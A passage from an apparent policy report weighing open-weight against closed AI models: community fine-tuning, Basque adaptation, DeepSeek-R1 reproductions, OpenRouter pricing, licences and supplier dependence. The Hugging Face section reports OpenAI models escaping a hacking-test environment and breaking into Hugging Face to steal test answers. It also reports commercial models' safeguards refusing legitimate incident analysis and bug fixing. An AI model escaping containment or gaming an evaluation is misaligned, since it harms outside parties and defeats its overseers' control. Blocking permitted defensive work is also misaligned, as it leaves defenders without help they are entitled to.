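A closed provider could satisfy some of these motives by keeping each model version unchanged, charging a flat fee and promising not to retain data. But it would be less likely to lift its restrictions for anonymous customers.

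Lee and colleagues also describe how members built on one another's work. One member published WizardVicunaLM, a fine-tuned model with a new training method, but didn't release larger versions. When others asked for them, several volunteers donated computing power to train versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights, then shared compressed copies with everyone. When people published compressed models without testing them, other members pooled test results to find out how much each level of compression reduced quality.

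If customers shared fine-tuned models inside a closed provider's service, other customers could change those models only in ways the service allowed, and could not shrink them to run on a phone. The volunteers who trained the larger versions of WizardVicunaLM needed no agreement with its creator or the company behind the original model beyond the licence terms.

### Teaching a model Basque

Fewer than a million people speak Basque, so large companies have little commercial reason to serve them well. *Latxa* (Etxaniz, Sainz and colleagues, 2024) adapted Meta's open-weight Llama 2, which had been trained mostly on English, by continuing its original training on 4.3 million Basque documents containing 4.2 billion tokens. The resulting models had 7 to 70 billion weights.

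Existing tests in Basque were scarce, so the team made new ones from official language exams, public service exams, reading exercises and trivia. Latxa beat every earlier open model in the comparison by a wide margin. It was competitive with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo in language proficiency but did worse on reading comprehension and questions that required knowledge.

GPT-4 Turbo's results show that a closed model can handle a language with few speakers well without their help. But the speakers then depend on the company to keep supporting the language. With open weights, a university group could collect the text, decide what counted as good Basque, and publish the result for others to improve.

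A developer of a closed model could have offered the same training as a service. Ordinary fine-tuning interfaces would not have been enough, because they are designed for small files of prompts and answers rather than billions of tokens of raw text. A partnership with the developer could have solved that for Basque, but speakers of each neglected language would need their own.

### What hosted services can replace

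Companies that adapt a closed model usually do it in one of three ways. With hosted fine-tuning, they send examples to the provider to train the model on. With a plugin, they connect the model to another program, such as a booking system, so it can look things up or take actions. With a private cloud deployment, the model runs inside a customer's account at a cloud company, under a contract that limits who can see the data.

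These cover much ordinary business use. Seger and colleagues' example of integration progress is Duolingo, a language-learning app that built a tutor on an OpenAI model without having its weights. They suggest that developers or independent auditors review plugins before publication, which would let the public invent uses while reviewers catch dangerous ones. For firms that need to test a product more deeply, they suggest a gated download, with checks on the recipient.

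A provider of hosted fine-tuning still decides which training data to accept and can end the service, as OpenAI is doing with its self-serve platform.

Private cloud deployment does not help customers who have no internet connection or who are legally barred from sending data to any outside company. For them, a developer can install its model on locked machines on their own premises. Google has offered Gemini this way since 2025, including on machines cut off from the internet. A village clinic probably can't buy such a system, though a ministry can.

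| Use | Closest closed arrangement | Does it cover the use? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answering in a company's style | Hosted fine-tuning | Yes |
| Looking things up in a company's database | Plugin | Yes |
| Handling confidential records | Private cloud | Yes, where law and contract allow the transfer |
| Working without a connection | Locked machines on the premises | For customers who can afford it |
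| Learning a language from billions of tokens | Special training by the developer | Only if the developer agrees |
| Passing on a model for others to change again | Sharing inside the developer's service | Only within the service's limits |
| A purpose the developer forbids | None | No |

The last row includes scams and weapons as well as horror stories. It also includes legitimate work that a provider's filters cannot distinguish from an attack, a common problem in cybersecurity.

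### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, the company whose website hosts most of the open-weight models discussed so far. News reports said the company turned to a Chinese model because American ones refused to help. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms the main points.

The attacker uploaded a dataset that made one of Hugging Face's machines run malicious code. The attacker then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and wanted to use AI models to work out what had happened. Its staff first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but analysing the log required submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

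The staff then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on their own machines and used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days and didn't require sending the attacker's data or the credentials outside the company.

Hugging Face did not name the models that had blocked it, and the account of the refusals comes from the company itself, which has an interest in the story because its business depends on open models. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, drew a stronger conclusion than the disclosure did. He told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that closed models are dangerous to rely on during an attack, and that open ones "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission". In the disclosure, Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted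 models, and advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attackers were two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with some safeguards off. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI also confirmed that Hugging Face was already using open models to reconstruct the attack when the two companies' teams first spoke.

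In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) finds it striking that a Chinese model helped an American company defend itself against an American model. TNW, a technology news site, calls the sequence of events uncomfortable for American developers, but adds that Delangue is an interested party and that Hugging Face has sought $100 million worth of computing power from OpenAI.

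David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, concluded that American developers should drop such limits. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he also said that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on. However, a developer could solve the problem by lifting the limits only for defenders, if it could identify them in advance. OpenAI had a programme for this, called trusted access, but added Hugging Face only after the attack.

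### Vetted access for defenders

Anthropic has described how such access works in the most detail. *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that in April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software access to Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

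The programme has since grown. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the company's current model for security and biology research, which only vetted users can get. Those in security apply through a scheme with three levels, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

| Level | Work it covers | Who may apply | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious code, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
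| Red Team | Authorised test attacks, building attack tools | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | None; the US government takes part in the review |

The first level covers the kind of work Hugging Face was doing. If the company had joined such a programme in advance, it might not have needed GLM-5.2. But Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still block some permitted work, and its published terms do not show how often that happens in a real emergency.

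A two-day review can take longer than an attack. Approved users also have to meet security requirements, such as replacing their API keys at least every seven days. A security firm needs separate approval to use the model for its clients, and it cannot yet sell a product that lets clients prompt the model directly. By default, Anthropic keeps the data for 30 days to look for misuse, though some customers are exempt. It is preparing a system that will store the monitored data on the customer's side. This would remove much of this objection, but customers would still send their prompts to a model running elsewhere.

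Access can also disappear. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that, to comply, the company had to switch both models off for every customer. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Defenders who relied on Mythos 5 lost it for at least 18 days because of a dispute they had no part in. A government could also ban the use of a Chinese open-weight model, but it could not make a downloaded copy stop working.

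Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) suggests that when AI companies choose who gets their strongest models, they help decide which security firms can compete.

*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tools meant to help more defenders without letting them use the model directly. The tools run the model in the background and return only a finished result, such as a suggested repair, so a customer can have its software scanned but cannot ask the model to write an attack.

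Whether vetted access or open weights are better depends on the job. Vetted access suits someone searching old software for unknown flaws, who has time to apply and benefits from using the strongest model, since open-weight models trail by several months in cybersecurity. Someone who has to read 17,000 log entries during an attack needs a good enough model that is available immediately and allowed to see all the data. Vetted access could serve that person better if providers enrolled likely targets ahead of time and answered emergency requests within minutes. If a company may not send stolen credentials to anyone, providers would also have to let it run a model on its own machines.

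Open weights have a drawback in this case as well, since attackers can download the same models. A small firm without suitable hardware would have to rent it or send its logs to a hosting company, giving up some of the privacy that Hugging Face gained.

### What DeepSeek-R1 made possible

Seger and colleagues expected advances at the frontier to come almost exclusively from large laboratories in leading countries, though others could contribute ideas.

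The first big test of that expectation came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1. R1 reasons at length in writing before it answers, and it performed comparably to OpenAI's closed model o1. DeepSeek had trained it partly by group relative policy optimisation, a form of the reward training at issue in the Qwen dispute. Training makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage, which compares its reward *r* with those of the model's other answers to the same question:

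*advantage = (r − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards in the group*

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

DeepSeek explained this method but did not release its training data or many of the settings. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reviews the attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results. The simpler approach was distillation, training one model on another's outputs. DeepSeek had done this, using 800,000 examples to teach smaller models R1's way of reasoning, but had not released the examples. Outsiders collected questions, had R1 answer them, threw out the wrong answers and trained other open-weight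 models on the rest.

The table compares four projects that all started from 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5. The test is AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard problems from an American mathematics competition.

| Project | Training examples | Score on AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek's own distilled model | 800,000 | 72.6% |
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7% |
| Light-R1 | About 79,000, in two stages | 73.0% |
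| LIMO, which also used reasoning by people and other models | 817 | 57.1% |

The first three results are effectively tied, because one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. Within a hundred days, outsiders had matched DeepSeek's distilled model with data that anyone could use. But all of these scores may be inflated. Zhang and colleagues found that only two of the projects they reviewed, Light-R1 and LIMO, reported a proper check for test questions in their training data. Light-R1's team found that questions from another popular test had leaked into several of the public datasets.

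These projects needed R1's written reasoning and permission to train on it, which DeepSeek's licence gave, but they did not strictly need R1's weights. A closed developer could sell both the reasoning and the permission through an API, though it would be helping its competitors. The projects did need the weights of Qwen, the model they were training.

Other groups repeated the reinforcement learning itself, and some improved it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., 2025) identified two biases in DeepSeek's method. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards for each question gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong. The method also spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over its length, so each token is penalized less in a longer answer, and the model learns to ramble when it is wrong. The team corrected both biases and trained a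 model with about 7 billion weights that scored 43.3% on AIME 2024. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes this as the best result among open reproductions of this kind.

This is the sort of contribution Seger and colleagues thought open communities could make. Anyone who builds a leading model can use the correction, though Liu's team did not build one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write in *International AI Safety Report* (2025) that closed developers frequently adopt techniques from open-weight models, and that ideas also flow the other way. Closed laboratories seldom publish how they train their models, so nobody outside them can measure how much they gain from open-weight work.

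### A leading coding model built on Kimi

A more direct challenge to Seger's expectation came from Cursor, an American company that makes programming software. Instead of training a large model from scratch, it started with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor's research team, 2026) describes how Cursor first continued the model's original training, using mostly code, and then used large-scale reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Rush says in *A technical report on Composer 2* that these tasks closely imitated the conditions in which Cursor's customers use the model.

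Composer 2 scored at the level of the best models on several public coding tests. Its successor, built on the same base, ranked third on an independent index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. A company can therefore get close to the frontier in one field without paying for all of a model's training. Cursor is well funded, though, and a university group could not easily have afforded the second stage of training.

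According to a Moonshot statement quoted by Willison (2026), Cursor used a platform run by another company, Fireworks, under a commercial agreement, so it did not have to run the model itself. A closed developer could in principle similarly let a customer train its model heavily on a protected platform. But Cursor competes with the coding products of OpenAI and Anthropic, so either company would have had good reason to refuse.

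### Chinese releases and the dispute over distillation

The Chinese open-weight models of 2026, including GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, have come within months of the best closed models. This partly fits what Seger and colleagues predicted, because the models come from companies with large budgets in a leading AI country, and closed American models still have the highest general scores. But Seger and colleagues contrasted well-resourced laboratories with open-source communities, and these companies are well-resourced laboratories that publish their weights.

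American officials and companies dispute how much of this progress is original. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026), an unnamed American official said that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

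DeepSeek has denied the charge in the case of R1. It told reviewers of a paper on R1, published in *Nature* in September 2025, that the model had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. It conceded that the web pages used to train the underlying model might contain text written by other AI systems.

The work on R1 makes both accounts plausible. Liu's team improved a model's reasoning with rewards alone, so a developer can do this without copying a stronger model. But LIMO reached 57.1% with only 817 examples. If so few examples can bring out that much ability in a model with a good foundation, a developer could gain a lot by copying so little that it would be hard to notice among millions of ordinary requests. Outsiders don't have the developers' training data or the American companies' logs, which could help settle the question.

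How much credit open release deserves depends partly on how much Chinese developers rely on distillation. If they rely mainly on it, their releases spread existing abilities to more people but do little to advance the frontier. If most of the work is their own, other laboratories can learn from it and everyone progresses faster. Keeping weights private doesn't prevent distillation, which requires only a model's answers.

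### When faster progress is a benefit

Some people count any acceleration as a gain. Forlini describes venture capitalists and policy analysts who want the United States to move as fast as possible to stay ahead of China and think concern about safety is slowing it down. Seger and colleagues count faster capability progress as a benefit of open release only if it adds more to the good that models do than to the likelihood and severity of harm. They note that researchers disagree strongly about whether acceleration is desirable at all.

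Cybersecurity shows why the timing matters. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders first so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a model of similar ability. If open-weight models catch up in six months, defenders have about six months to make repairs. If open release speeds up progress, they might have only three, although they could also use the better open models. Faster progress would do mostly good in work such as translating medical leaflets, where there are no flaws to repair before attackers find them.

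Seger and colleagues suggest that the public can sometimes benefit from a powerful model without having access to it. A system that designs medicines might also design poisons, so a few trusted people could run it and make the medicines available to everyone who needs them. Anthropic's tools that return only finished repairs follow the same principle. This approach works when people know in advance what product they want, as patients do. It would have helped little at Hugging Face, where staff did not yet know what the attacker had done and had to keep asking the model new questions.

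## Depending less on a few suppliers

Customers who never alter a model can still gain from published weights, because they can choose who runs it. Any company with enough accelerators can sell access to an open-weight model, whereas only the developer and its partners can sell access to a closed one. A customer who trusts none of the companies selling access to an open-weight model can run a private copy.

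### How a downloadable model changes the bargain

The supplier of a closed model can raise its price until customers would rather use something else. For a given job, the limit is roughly:

*highest price = price of the alternative + value of the closed model's extra quality + cost of switching*

Suppose a customer uses a closed model for a job that would cost $20 on the best alternative. The closed model's better answers are worth another $30 to the customer, and switching would cost $10 per job, so the supplier can charge up to $60. If the only alternative is another closed model, its owner can charge $20 or $50 for the job. If the alternative is an open-weight model, rival hosts can undercut one another until the price is close to the cost of running it. As open-weight models improve, the $30 advantage in quality also shrinks. An open-weight model may therefore lower the price even for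 customers who stay with the closed one.

Changing hosts should also be easier than changing models. A company that moves from one closed model to another has to retest its prompts, because the new model responds differently. If it moves to another host of the same open-weight model, little should change except the price.

Hosts of the same open model can differ in practice. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured six open models on competing hosts in three rounds. The more expensive hosts were consistently faster, but price did not reliably predict quality or availability. On one host, a model performed almost normally on knowledge questions but failed badly at multi-step reasoning. A customer who wants to be able to switch hosts therefore has to test the alternative in advance.

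### When a supplier withdraws access

Anthropic has long refused to serve customers in China and some other countries. In September 2025, it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in those countries. A software firm in Singapore with a Chinese majority owner, for example, lost its right to use Claude, even if its work was harmless. Anthropic argued that the law in such countries can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that these companies might distil its models to build competing ones. OpenAI's products were also unavailable in China, which helped domestic models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu to grow, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

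The firm in Singapore could not have lost access to a downloaded model this way. That protection applies equally to harmless customers and to the ones Anthropic was worried about.

Governments can also force a supplier to withdraw. In June 2026, an American order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, by several accounts, the order was the first export control aimed at particular AI models rather than chips. Anthropic kept its other models running, so its customers could fall back on an older Claude, but they might not have that option if it happens again.

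A company that relies on a closed model can still benefit from open weights by keeping a tested open model in reserve, as Hugging Face advised defenders to do after its break-in.

### What customers paid in 2025

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, measured how much customers used and paid for open and closed models. Their data came from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests for both kinds of model to dozens of AI suppliers. They collected daily figures for each model from May to September 2025, using the lowest price any host charged, and also collected the models' scores on public tests.

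Open models had many more sellers than closed ones. DeepSeek-V3 was available from 16 hosts, while GPT-5 was available only from OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Claude Sonnet 4 had five listings, all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set the price. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the correlation was weak (−0.23).

| Average on OpenRouter, 2025 | Open models | Closed models |
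| --- | --- | --- |
| Price per million tokens of input, weighted by use | $0.23 | $1.86 |
| Share of tokens | About 20% | About 80% |
| Share of revenue | About 4% | About 96% |

Nagle and Yue attribute the price gap mainly to competition between hosts. Their comparison can't establish how much of the gap is due to competition, because the closed models may also have cost more to run. Developers of closed models also have to recover the cost of training from their customers, unlike companies that host someone else's model.

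The open models scored about 90% as high as the closed ones on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Some were both better and cheaper than a popular closed model. Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored 75% and cost $0.18 per million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67% and cost $2.00, yet GPT-4.1 got far more use. Controlling for price and test scores, Nagle and Yue found that open models got 63% to 88% less use than closed ones. The difference was statistically significant in some versions of the analysis but not all.

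They then estimated what customers could have saved. For each closed model in each week, they looked for an open model that was cheaper and scored higher, and calculated what would happen if all the closed model's traffic moved there. Their median estimate was a 70.6% cut in spending. They applied it to the whole market for model use through APIs, which they put at $35.1 billion for 2025:

*0.706 × $35.1 billion ≈ $24.8 billion*

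The estimate assumes that test scores capture everything customers care about, and that a marketplace with less than 1% of the market is representative of the whole. Much of the $24.8 billion would also have been a loss to the closed suppliers, so the figure does not measure new wealth.

A second calculation comes closer to the actual benefit of open weights. Nagle and Yue estimated how much more users of open models would have paid if those models had not existed and they had switched to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. The extra cost was $350 million to $1.23 billion across the market, or 1.0% to 3.5% of all spending. It was small partly because few people used open models, and partly because many of those models had a cheap closed equivalent, such as the smaller versions of Google's Gemini. But the calculation assumes that closed models' prices would have stayed the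 same, so it understates the benefit if competition from open models was holding those prices down. It also leaves out everyone who ran a model on their own machines.

### Why customers did not switch

Nagle and Yue list possible reasons for choosing closed models but could not measure how much each mattered. Customers may have known things that the tests missed, such as that a closed model made fewer factual errors in their line of work. A large supplier is also easier to hold responsible when something goes wrong. Other customers were misinformed. Some organisations told Nagle and Yue that using an open model would expose their data to competitors, or that foreign agents might intercept questions to a foreign model even if it ran on the customer's own machines.

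Switching costs alone could explain why many small customers stay with closed models. A company that processes a billion tokens a month would pay about $1,860 at the average closed price and $230 at the average open one. If switching takes $8,000 of an engineer's time, the company would recover that in about five months, and by then there will probably be a new model to consider. A company with a hundred times as much traffic would recover the $8,000 in less than two days.

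Better advice could help customers realize some of the $24.8 billion in missed savings if they are misinformed, but much of that saving was never available if they are paying for quality that tests don't measure.

### What changed in 2026

Customers have since moved a lot of work to open-weight models. Chinese models, most of which are open-weight, handled 4.5% of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter in the first half of 2025. By mid-2026 their share had reached 46% in one week, according to Park, citing a CNBC investigation. In the week to 22 November, six of the nine most-used models were Chinese, and those six handled 111 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

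The average price of a million paid tokens on OpenRouter also fell, from $0.88 in early January to $0.14 in late November, according to the marketplace's own figures, summarised in 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026). OpenRouter estimates that 28% of this fall came from customers moving to cheaper open-weight models, 33% from suppliers reusing text they had already processed, and 16% from a rise in the share of input tokens, which are cheaper than output tokens.

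The last two have a lot to do with agents, programs that call a model many times to finish one task and reread the same files as they go. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that agents sent 79% of the tokens in November, up from 19% a year earlier. Most of the fall in average price therefore cannot be credited directly to open weights, though competition from them may have pushed closed suppliers to cut prices too.

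Spending has shifted much less than token use. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens and roughly half of the spending, so its customers paid about seven times as much per token as everyone else. An earlier study of the marketplace, *State of AI* (2026), found that even very large price differences did not fully shift demand. Customers used closed models for their most valuable tasks and open ones for large volumes of lower-value work. Closed suppliers also did not lose business overall. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that after the releases of R1 and Kimi K3, use of open-weight models rose sharply and so did use of closed ones.

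All of these figures describe unusual customers. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) points out that people use OpenRouter because they want to be able to switch, and that its data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts and the developers' own apps. Open-weight models' share of the whole market is probably smaller than these figures suggest. But for customers who can switch easily, they have become a real alternative for routine work.

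### Who controls the chips, the data and the customers

Cheap models may leave most of the industry's power with the companies that already hold it. In *Open (For Business)*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) argue that companies use the word "open" loosely, often as marketing, and that few hands hold the resources needed to build and run large models. A start-up can download Kimi for free and still rent machines with Nvidia chips from Amazon or Microsoft. To train a rival to Kimi, it would need thousands of those chips and a huge collection of data. It may also have to compete for customers with an assistant that Microsoft or Google has already put into those customers' office software.

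Large companies can also profit from other people's improvements. If volunteers find a way to run Meta's Llama in half the memory, Meta can use the method on its own servers without paying them. Widder and colleagues see a similar pattern in PyTorch, a programming framework that began at Meta. Outside developers who learn PyTorch write tools that fit Meta's systems, and some later join Meta already knowing how those systems work. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) warn that large technology companies can use openness to entrench their power, even though it lets start-ups and researchers in.

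Even if all of this is true, release may still spread some power. Nvidia sells the chips but doesn't read a customer's prompts, refuse particular requests or retire the model. Whoever runs the model can do those things, and many companies in many countries can run an open-weight one. The profits may spread too. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, predicts that the leading closed laboratories will form an oligopoly like today's cloud market, while companies building on open models will capture more value in total, divided among far more of them. OpenRouter's spending figures do not yet match that forecast.

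Widder and colleagues' argument is harder to answer when it comes to who builds the next model. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* says that the top closed laboratories are improving as fast as ever, often in ways that public tests don't measure, while the Chinese laboratories that lead in open models keep complaining about a shortage of computing power. A published model gives its users the result of one expensive training run, but not the means to do another.

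### Why developers give models away

Companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then publish it usually expect to earn the money back some other way. Many sell a complement, something people use together with the model. When good models are free, people need more chips and rented machines to run them, which benefits Nvidia and the cloud companies. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists selling complements among the main reasons companies support open models, alongside scientific progress, fear of concentrated power and a belief that nobody should control such a technology.

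In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) used data from Hugging Face to build an economic model of developers' decisions about openness. They estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost to developers, which suggests that developers are counting on later benefits. A company in that position can stop releasing weights if its expectations change.

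The motives of the Chinese developers are harder to judge. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, thinks that Chinese industrial policy probably plays a part, but says that outsiders cannot tell how far the laboratories depend on state support. He also says that if the developers do rely on distillation, closed-model companies are paying much of the cost of open models. In that case the two kinds of supplier are less independent than they look, and if all customers switched to the cheaper open models, closed-model companies would lose the revenue that helps to produce those models.

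### Licences and the next version

The licence of an open-weight model may limit what people do with it. Lambert describes several sets of terms:

| Model | Terms |
| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek's models, GLM-5.2 | The MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell the model if they keep the notice |
| Kimi K3 | A separate agreement for hosting services above a $20 million revenue threshold; very large products must display the model's name |
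| Muse Spark Open, from Meta | A separate agreement for hosting services above $20 million |
| MiniMax M3 | A separate agreement above $20 million a year, and a list of forbidden uses |
| GLM-5.3 | A security review for companies above $10 billion |
| Gemma 1 to 3, from Google | A list of forbidden uses; Google may restrict use remotely |

Hardly any individual, university or small business will reach these thresholds. The $20 million limits matter because they apply to large hosts, whose competition is supposed to keep prices low. If Moonshot AI can charge every large host of Kimi K3 a fee, or refuse to make an agreement, it regains some of the control over price that it gave up by publishing the weights. Smaller hosts can still compete without permission, which limits how much Moonshot could charge.

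Developers can also change the terms from one version to the next. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence in June 2026 and attached the security review to GLM-5.3 in August. Google loosened its terms when it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, another permissive licence. Lambert notes that many of these conditions are untested in court and that the rules about displaying names have largely been ineffective. A large company with a legal department will probably obey the conditions anyway.

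A customer who has a copy of GLM-5.2 can keep using it under the old terms, but it will become outdated. If Z.ai stopped publishing models, the customer would lose nothing at first, but a year later its competitors would probably have much better models. The customer could fine-tune its copy for particular tasks, as Cursor did with Kimi on a large scale, but few could afford to bring an old model up to the frontier in everything. Several developers now publish strong models, so customers need not depend on any one of them. Customers would be left with outdated models only if most of these developers stopped publishing at about the same time, which is more likely if they are all in one country.

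### Influence through Chinese models

凤凰网 reports that seven of the ten developers with the most-used open-weight models on OpenRouter are Chinese, and that those seven account for 83% of the open-weight tokens. Dunivin found that scientists' choices also lean toward Chinese models.

These developers have less power over their users, in one respect, than American suppliers have over theirs. If a bank in Brazil runs Kimi on its own machines, Moonshot AI cannot read the bank's prompts or switch the model off. An American bank may have more to fear from its own government than from Moonshot. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering sanctions on Chinese developers of open models over the alleged theft of American technology. Sanctions could make it risky for American companies to host these models.

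Being free to run a model doesn't give users influence over what its developer trained it to say. Chinese regulations require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a model trained to comply can give the same evasive answers to users in other countries. A school in Nairobi can run such a model without a connection to China, but its pupils may still get the Chinese government's account of Taiwan.

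People with the weights can train the model to answer differently. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. But someone has to notice a problem before they can fix it, and a slight bias in a summary of a trade dispute is harder to spot than a flat refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. Most users will also use the model as the developer trained it.

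American models also carry their developers' choices abroad. Users who dislike those choices have more ways to change them when the weights are open, which gives them more control over a model's opinions. But open release also gives the developers of the most popular open models a great deal of influence over everyone who doesn't use that control, and most of those developers are currently Chinese.

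### Other ways to depend less on suppliers

Governments and customers can reduce some kinds of dependence without any new release of weights.

| Measure | Dependence it reduces | Dependence that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition law | On suppliers that shut out rivals or tie products together | On the developer for access, and on governments that can order a shutdown |
| Several closed suppliers | On one company's prices, rules and survival | On the few countries where the suppliers are based |
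| Guaranteed service by contract | On the supplier's goodwill | On courts and governments; small customers get weaker terms |
| Public computing resources | On commercial owners of chips | On whoever supplies the model |
| Publicly funded models | On private developers' decisions about training and release | On continued public funding |
| Taxes and profit-sharing | On voluntary generosity for a share of the gains | On the same suppliers for the service itself |

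Competition law works best against particular abuses. A regulator can block a merger, or stop a cloud company that owns a model from denying computing power to rival developers. These cases often take years, and no regulator can make a supplier's rivals as good as the supplier.

For many businesses, the simplest protection is to use several closed suppliers. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, a company that had already tested its product with OpenAI's models could switch to them within hours. Competition between closed suppliers also keeps prices down, as the cheap versions of Gemini did in 2025. But the leading closed suppliers are American, so a company in Shanghai may find all of them unavailable, and one order from the US government could affect every foreign customer. A customer worried about that needs a supplier in another country or its own copy of a model's weights.

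Contracts could come closer to the security of having a copy. A bank might negotiate fixed prices, two years' notice before a model is retired, and escrow, in which an independent company stores the model's weights and passes them to an agreed host if the developer goes bankrupt or breaks the contract. The supplier could not take the model away, and the weights would stay private. Software buyers already make similar escrow arrangements for source code. A small firm could not negotiate these terms alone, but a government or trade association might do so on its behalf. Escrow would not help against an export order either, since the order could also bind the company holding the weights.

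Public computing resources address the part of the problem that Widder and colleagues emphasise, but a university with free computing time still needs someone to supply a model.

Funding a model publicly also lets a country decide what the model learns. The public consortium behind Apertus, the Swiss national model, chose the training data itself, so Swiss users don't have to accept the choices of a company in California or Beijing. But the largest version of Apertus has 70 billion weights, a small fraction of the number in the newest Kimi. A country can rely on a model of that size to translate forms or answer questions about public services, but it will still want one of the leading models for difficult programming. Larger consortia could narrow the gap if governments were willing to pay for a new training run every year or so. Public ownership doesn't require open weights, since a government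 could offer its model only through a public API, but its citizens would then depend on the government.

Taxes and profit-sharing can spread the money made from AI, but neither would better protect the firm in Singapore that lost access to Claude. Seger and colleagues distinguished control over the development of AI, control over its use, and a share in its profits. They accepted that open release lets more people develop and use models, but thought it did much less to spread the profits. The figures from OpenRouter fit that view, since open-weight models can carry much of the traffic while closed suppliers take much of the money. Under one proposal, the windfall clause, an AI company promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. If it pledged 20% of annual profits above $100 billion and then earned $150 billion, it would pay out $10 billion. A tax could collect the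 same sum without relying on a promise, but the money would go mainly to countries with the power to tax the company.

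## A public say in decisions about AI

A school that downloads a model can decide how its own pupils use it, but gains no say in what the developer builds next, how the model behaves for everyone else or what the law allows. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) distinguish influence over such decisions from three other goals: wider use, wider participation in development and fairer sharing of profits. They warn against confusing any of the four goals with easier access to AI.

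Researchers often write as if democratising a technology meant only giving people access to it. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examines papers that claim to democratise a technology. Their main aim was to let more people use it, but 75% of the papers stated no goal and 59% did not explain how the change would happen.

### What open release gives the public

Seger and colleagues judged that open release does less for public influence over decisions about AI than for any of the other three goals. It lets more people take part in development and steer it a little, but most of the public cannot program or train a model. When a hospital buys an AI system, a nurse there does not gain a say in it just because an engineer somewhere else can download the weights. Seger and colleagues add that the people who build open models tend to be similar in wealth, culture, gender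 and location, so giving them power is not the same as giving it to the public.

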